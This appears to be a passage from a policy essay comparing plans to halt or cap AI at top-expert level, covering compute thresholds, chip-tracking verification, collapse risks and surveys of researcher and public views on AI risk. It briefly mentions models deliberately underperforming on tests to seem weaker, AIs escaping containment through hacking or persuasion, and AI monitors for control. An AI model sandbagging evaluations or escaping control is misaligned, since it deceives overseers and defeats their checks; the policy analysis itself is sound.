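| Forbidden | Models above a cap that rises to top-expert level and then stays there | Models that combine high autonomy, generality and capability, and training runs above 10^27 operations | Training runs above 10^24 operations, and research that leads towards superintelligence |
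| May continue | Training below the cap, and very wide use of AI | Narrow AI, and general tools under human direction | Use of existing AI, and training of small models |
| Verification | Chip tracking, inspected data centres, public research | Chip tracking, and limits built into hardware | Chip tracking, inspections, and checks on researchers |
| Ends when | Researchers can produce and verify trustworthy AI | Countries agree to lift the limits | People can develop superintelligence safely |

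Aguirre's rule targets what makes AI dangerous, but it is harder to apply than it looks. Developers can easily make a general question-answering model autonomous by giving it tools and letting it run in a loop. The rule might once have prevented such agents, but companies were already selling them by 2026, so enforcing it now would mean taking them away from customers.

The two compute limits differ by a factor of a thousand. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in a little over six years a developer could do within the lower limit what takes the higher one today. A halt treaty therefore also has to restrict research.

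Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has drawbacks. It would mean giving up useful AI, ending the United States' lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. They also accept that it creates some openings for authoritarian abuse, but think it creates fewer than the present course does.

A plan for a halt should give a reason to expect that the world would be better prepared when the halt ended. Yudkowsky and Soares's reason is human intelligence enhancement. The AI Futures Project calls Plan S a serious option that might be better than Plan A. But one of its members doubts that enhancement could raise the intelligence of whole populations in less than 30 years, and points out that smarter people might build superintelligence faster. If enhancement takes 30 years, the agreement would last long enough only in the better rows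 of the collapse table.

### What counts as a level

AI has no single level of capability at which to stop, because it is far better at some tasks than others and its skills improve at different rates. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), say that AI capabilities are doubling every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity. At those rates, software development capabilities would grow about 11-fold in two years and cybersecurity capabilities about 28-fold, so a cap that fitted both at the start would no longer fit both.

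Plan A holds AI capabilities at the level where AI outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The hold begins only once AI meets that standard on the last few of these tasks, and by then its best skills could be far beyond any human's. If those skills include hacking or manipulation, a data centre designed to contain AI with the skills of top experts may have to contain a much more dangerous system.

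A better plan would limit each of the skills an AI would need to escape or cause mass harm, and leave its other skills unrestricted. Plan A partly does this by requiring evidence that the AIs are too weak at hacking and persuasion to escape. But a good alignment researcher and a good saboteur need many of the same skills, including writing software, understanding how models work and noticing flaws that others have missed.

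Models can become more capable even after developers stop training them. Developers find better tools and instructions for an existing model, and they can run more copies of it or let it think for longer. A model that recognises a test might also do badly on purpose to appear weaker than it is. A billion copies of an expert-level model, working together, could do things that no single expert can, so a cap on the capability of each model has to come with a cap on the compute used to run it.

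Regulators can set a workable cap without an exact measure of intelligence. They could limit training compute, test for particular dangerous skills, restrict changes to approved models and leave a wide margin for error. But a wider margin below D also brings the hold closer to U. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wants people to use AI monitors to stay in control, which would require a cap on the rate of progress. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

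### Pausing now or pausing at human level

Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, argues that pausing at human level would be harder than pausing now, because more money would be at stake, secret research would be easier, and the AI meant to help with safety would also speed up capability research.

His point about secrecy is the most serious. A secret project today needs hundreds of talented researchers, who may talk, resign or be missed by their colleagues, but once AI reaches human level it would need only chips. If a country's chips could run a billion expert AIs, hiding 1.5 percent of those chips would let it run 15 million in secret. Cheating would also get results much sooner. The AI Futures Project's full-speed scenario takes 18 months to get from automated coding to top-expert AI, while Forethought warns that after a long pause a project that broke the rules might need only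 a week to reach superintelligence. Inspectors who visit every three months would have about six chances to catch a project that took 18 months, but would probably miss one that took a week.

The argument about money is weaker. A hold lets companies keep selling what they have already built, so they give up only the additional profit from going further. In Jones's model, people also become less willing to gamble with their lives as they get richer, unless they value extra consumption very highly. Voters who already had cures for most diseases and a large income might well be content to wait. But general prosperity doesn't reduce the desire of companies and governments to be ahead of each other.

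The case for waiting is that stronger AI would be more useful for research, verification equipment would be ready, and people would have seen more of the danger. Plan A relies on the last of these. In the story, the US government acts only after several alarming episodes convince it that it is losing control, much as the geneticists before Asilomar paused only when the danger was close.

The case for building better assistants depends on how much existing ones can do. Experiments by Chen and colleagues showed that agents could already reduce well-understood failures at low cost. If researchers can use the AI of 2026 for several years of useful safety work, there is little reason to build something more dangerous first. There is a good reason to build more capable AI if the important problems need judgment that those agents lack.

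Dickens's argument is weaker against Plan A than against a plan that lets the race run until AI reaches human level. Plan A stops development in 2029, sets up inspections while models are weaker, and then lets capabilities rise under a cap. This order seems better because governments would have about five years to find out whether the inspections worked before they had to rely on them at the most dangerous level. If the inspections failed early on, governments could refuse to raise the cap, and Dickens would have been right about where to stop.

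An early stop depends on political will that may not exist until AI becomes more frightening. But nobody needs to choose now between stopping early and stopping late, because chip tracking and monitoring equipment are useful for both. Fist and colleagues want the government to develop verification technology even though they aren't sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm.

### Life during the hold

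Holding AI at top-expert level would still change the economy enormously. In Plan A, AI and robots do about 85 percent of work by 2035, and only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037. The government supports everyone else with a citizens' dividend, which according to Alexander rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices.

The 2026 review *Plan A by AI 2040* reports that the US economy in the scenario grows by a little over 80 percent a year from 2033 to 2039, and describes growth of 30 to 60 percent a year as more likely. Over seven years, growth of 80 percent a year would make the economy about 61 times as large, while growth of 30 to 60 percent would make it 6 to 27 times as large. Either rate would change people's lives faster than any political system has had to manage.

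Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stayed at its 2026 level, over 20 years it would transform society about as much as the internet did. Semafor's *View* (2026) likewise argues that existing capabilities could support years of innovation and growth. This strengthens the case for a lower stopping point, at least for people who would rather have a slower transformation than a cure for cancer by 2035.

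Unequal economic growth could restart the race. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise ninefold in ten years. Plan A therefore has countries limit their growth to one doubling a year by trading permits for compute. It also confines AI-assisted industry to special zones that all sides can inspect, partly to stop anyone from turning medical research into biological weapons. These rules may be necessary, but they would extend a treaty about training AI to much of the world economy.

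### Who runs the brakes

Anyone who can decide which AI may exist has extraordinary power. A government could learn its rivals' secrets through the inspections, exempt its own military, or shut down a company whose owners opposed it. Fist and colleagues warn against creating a regulator that someone could misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

Plan A is meant to spread power by making research public, letting many companies reach the frontier and putting compute in other countries. But the United States and China still control the chips and set the cap. Alexander describes the remaining countries as observers who don't quite have a vote. They follow the rules in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth. The post *AI 2040* (2026) questions whether this is really a deal, objecting that it would let the two powers impose their will on everyone else and that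 countries would hesitate to sign. The objection is fair, though an unrestrained race between the same two powers would leave other countries with no say.

The US and China would also have to agree on these powers. The blog post *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) argues that sharing a fear isn't enough to produce a deal. Each side will want to know who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who may inspect sites connected with the military. Plan A attracts China by giving it much of what it wants, which could make the deal harder to sell to Americans. The story avoids this problem by assuming a wise US government. That is acceptable for testing whether a policy would work once adopted, but it does little to show how to get the policy adopted.

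### If the hold breaks, or never ends

A hold at top-expert level probably has to last for less time than a halt, but its collapse would be much more dangerous. If a halt treaty failed, countries would have to rebuild data centres, retrain researchers and repeat years of work, although theft and better algorithms might shorten the delay. If Plan A failed in 2037, both sides would already have enormous amounts of compute and vast numbers of expert AIs able to build their successors.

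Each side's threat to destroy the other's data centres should discourage defection, but it could also cause the arrangement to collapse, for the same reasons that Carlsmith considers deterrence by sabotage unstable. The arrangement is safest if each side could respond slowly and still win, which is the opposite of the situation Forethought describes.

The hold could also last too long. Alexander, who supports Plan A, is uneasy about preventing technological progress, because societies that do it can slide into poverty and pessimism that are very hard to escape. This concern applies more to a severe halt than to Plan A, in which the economy grows faster during the hold than at any time in history. If medicine also cured ageing, people alive then would lose much less by waiting than people do now, though they would still go without whatever only superintelligence could provide.

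A permanent hold at an intermediate level would eventually lead to catastrophe as long as running billions of expert AIs carries some danger each year. The risk accumulates, as it would if technology stopped advancing in the middle of a time of perils. Only research that keeps reducing the danger, or a retreat to weaker AI, would avoid this.

The people in charge might still keep extending the hold, because Plan A ends with them handing some of the most important decisions to AIs. Many people reject that whatever the tests show. Mowshowitz says every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. Anyone who agrees with him would treat a hold at top-expert level as permanent, and would have to accept its yearly danger or find a way to remove it.

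## What experts and the public say they prefer

Plans like these need support from voters, officials and the people who build AI. Surveys give some idea of how much support they would get and how dangerous respondents think AI is. But pollsters usually ask about speed, safety research and risk in separate questions, so respondents rarely have to choose between slowing down, funding more research and holding AI at an intermediate level.

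### What AI researchers want

The longest-running survey of AI researchers began in 2016 and has had four rounds. AI Impacts published the latest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers it collected in December 2024. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

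The table compares their answers with the previous round, which AI Impacts described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Share most optimistic about much slower progress | 5% | 9% |
| Median chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
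| Mean chance | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |

AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In 2024, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. Either side could cite these results, since 63 percent chose the current pace or slower and the same share chose the current pace or faster.

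Researchers agree much more about safety research, with 72 percent wanting more or much more of it. Only 34 percent chose a slower pace, so at least 38 percent want more safety research without preferring slower progress. But more safety research is easier to support, because respondents didn't have to say what companies should give up to fund it.

The respondents may not all have had the same research in mind. In the same survey, 83 percent considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Someone worried about false information might spend the extra money on detecting deepfakes, which would do little to make a superintelligence safe.

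The answers predate the incidents of 2026 and probably underrepresent the frontier companies, whose staff now publish less at these venues. Some of those staff gave their view in the July letter. A newer but much smaller survey suggests that opinion among researchers may have moved too. Almost 40 percent of the 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews questioned between 1 and 9 October 2026 wanted to slow the development of the most advanced AI, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

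In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it, apparently in the same survey. The figures "almost 40 percent" and "more than half" probably differ because the reporters added together different answers. With 103 people, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points even for a random sample, so 40 percent isn't clearly different from the 34 percent who preferred a slower pace in 2024.

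### How to read the risk estimates

The median estimate of the chance of catastrophe doubled from 5 to 10 percent between the last two rounds of the AI Impacts survey, but opinion probably changed less than that. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. In 2024, 51 percent of researchers put the chance at 10 percent or more, just enough to bring the median to 10. The mean rose by about 2 percentage points.

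People who fear AI may also be keener to answer surveys about it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains that the invitations don't mention risk and that AI Impacts pays respondents so that less interested people will take part. She also found that respondents in the 2023 round who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5 percent, the same as respondents overall.

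This is good evidence that committed campaigners didn't produce the result. It is weaker evidence that the estimates are reliable, because people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same answer as everyone else.

Even after correcting for a strong bias in who replied, many researchers would still be concerned. If researchers who put the risk at 10 percent or more had been twice as likely to reply as the others in 2024, their true share would be 34 percent rather than 51 percent.

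Selection can matter far more when people choose to attend an event about AI risk. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The organisers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have led people to imagine a world without new safety rules.

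Researchers who describe their worries in their own words rarely mention extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents thousands of such answers, and Portfolio reports that only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk as their main concern. According to AI Impacts, the survey's response rate was 4 percent. The result is compatible with the higher risk estimates, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still think of deepfakes first.

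Which pathway someone should prefer depends on how quickly they expect research to reduce the risk, as well as on how large they think the risk is. If we treat a person's estimate as the risk of launching superintelligence today, we can apply the simple stopping rule from Bostrom's models, with Carlsmith's death rate of 0.75 percent a year. If research reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, someone who starts at 10 percent should wait 3.6 years, while someone who starts at 5 percent shouldn't wait at all. But if research reduces it by only 2 percent a year, even someone who starts at 25 percent should launch immediately, as long as they count only people alive today. AI Impacts asks researchers how large the risk is, but not how quickly they expect safety research to reduce it.

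Survey respondents can allow for future safety work, new laws and the possibility that AI never becomes that powerful, so their answers aren't really estimates of the risk of launching today, either. For a similar reason, Gan argues that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general forecast of AI catastrophe.

### Forecasts under different policies

Estimating a policy's effect requires estimates of the risk with and without it. The AI Futures Project gives both, 75 percent at full speed and 40 percent under a risk cap, but these are the judgments of one small group. Gan also cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 75 percent for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. The two 75 percent figures describe different problems, since a takeoff at either speed could include a lot of safety research or very little.

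Larger groups have also made forecasts that depend on policy. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, more than 270 experts surveyed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative put the chance of catastrophic harm in the next five years at 10 percent if nobody introduces more safeguards. They counted anything that killed over a million people or cost over $100 billion. The cyberattack that Amodei fears would qualify, even if humanity recovered fully. Judging how much the safeguards would help also requires an estimate of the risk with them in place.

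*Existential risk from AI survey results*, an older survey of people working on long-term AI risk, included a question about the risk from doing too little technical safety research. Each answer puts an upper limit on how much risk more research could remove, but doesn't show how much research would be enough. One reader noted that the estimates were notably higher than those given for similar questions in three earlier anonymous surveys.

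Field's survey of AI experts came closer to asking about timing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the four positions they could choose from: never build AGI, build it eventually but not soon, build it soon but not as fast as possible, or develop more powerful systems as fast as possible. Someone who wanted to reach AGI soon and then stop there for ten years would have to choose the third, as would someone who wanted companies to be only slightly more cautious than they are now. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field also found that many of these experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

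For *Expert Survey* (2025), experts rated 105 areas of AI reliability and security research by importance and by how easily researchers could make progress. These ratings could guide how to use any extra time gained by slowing AI. A government planning a pause would also need to know which areas require stronger models and which would take years regardless of funding.

Survey researchers would learn more by asking each person to estimate the risk under several specific policies, such as the present course, the present course with five times as much safety research, a two-year pause starting now, and a two-year pause once AI matches top experts. The answers would still be guesses, but they would show whether people disagree about how dangerous AI is or about what would reduce the danger.

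### Experts have expected too little progress

Researchers' views on pace also depend on how soon they expect powerful AI. Someone who expects machines to outperform people at everything in 2042 may see no reason to slow down in the next five years, but might answer differently if they expected it in 2030.

Recent forecasts of AI progress have been too slow. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a survey that opened on 20 April. It asked respondents how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR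 added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its results, and the model had already nearly reached the forecasts for the end of the year.

This weakens any plan that relies on having a decade for safety research at the present pace. If capabilities arrive sooner than experts expect, researchers will have less time unless someone slows development. It doesn't prove that experts also underestimate the danger, because the benchmark measures what AI can do and not how well people can control it.

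The dates are uncertain even before anyone compares them with events. In the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, the median date for being able to automate every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the median date for being able to automate every task. Because occupations are made up of tasks, such a large gap suggests that many researchers don't have a settled forecast.

Readers can also mistake what forecasters predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of its members would say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23 percent. The institute first presented this figure as the chance of rapid progress, then corrected the description after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The two are different, because a panellist who was certain that 23 of 100 colleagues would choose the rapid scenario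 would give it almost no chance of being the majority's choice.

### What the public would accept

Public opinion affects what governments can do about AI, though it can't establish how dangerous AI is. In October 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the survey, 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that people would lose control of it. Among those who had used chatbots, 85 percent found them at least somewhat helpful. These views are compatible, and a pause in training stronger models would let people keep the chatbots they have.

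NDTV also reports a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a US think tank that favours stronger regulation, in which 83 percent of Americans wanted to regulate AI or slow its development. Because that figure combines two different policies, it doesn't show how many people support a slowdown. The total would be the same, for example, if 50 percent wanted only rules against misuse and 33 percent wanted slower development.

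In the same poll, 65 percent said American companies should pace AI development even if China doesn't agree to. This result is more informative because respondents had to consider one of the main drawbacks of slowing down alone. It suggests that voters might accept a slowdown by one country, though support could fall if the question also mentioned delayed medical treatments or lower investment returns.

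The public is warier of AI than experts are and expects slower progress. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 17 percent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56 percent of AI experts. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success, the public's median answer was 2037 and the experts' was 2030. If AI advances as quickly as the experts expect, many voters will be surprised, which could increase support for a slowdown.

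Majority support doesn't ensure that a government will act. People who tell pollsters they favour a slowdown may care more about wages or health care when they vote, and President Trump rejected a slowdown in September despite polls like these. An international agreement would also need China's consent, and polls of Americans don't measure what terms the Chinese government would accept.
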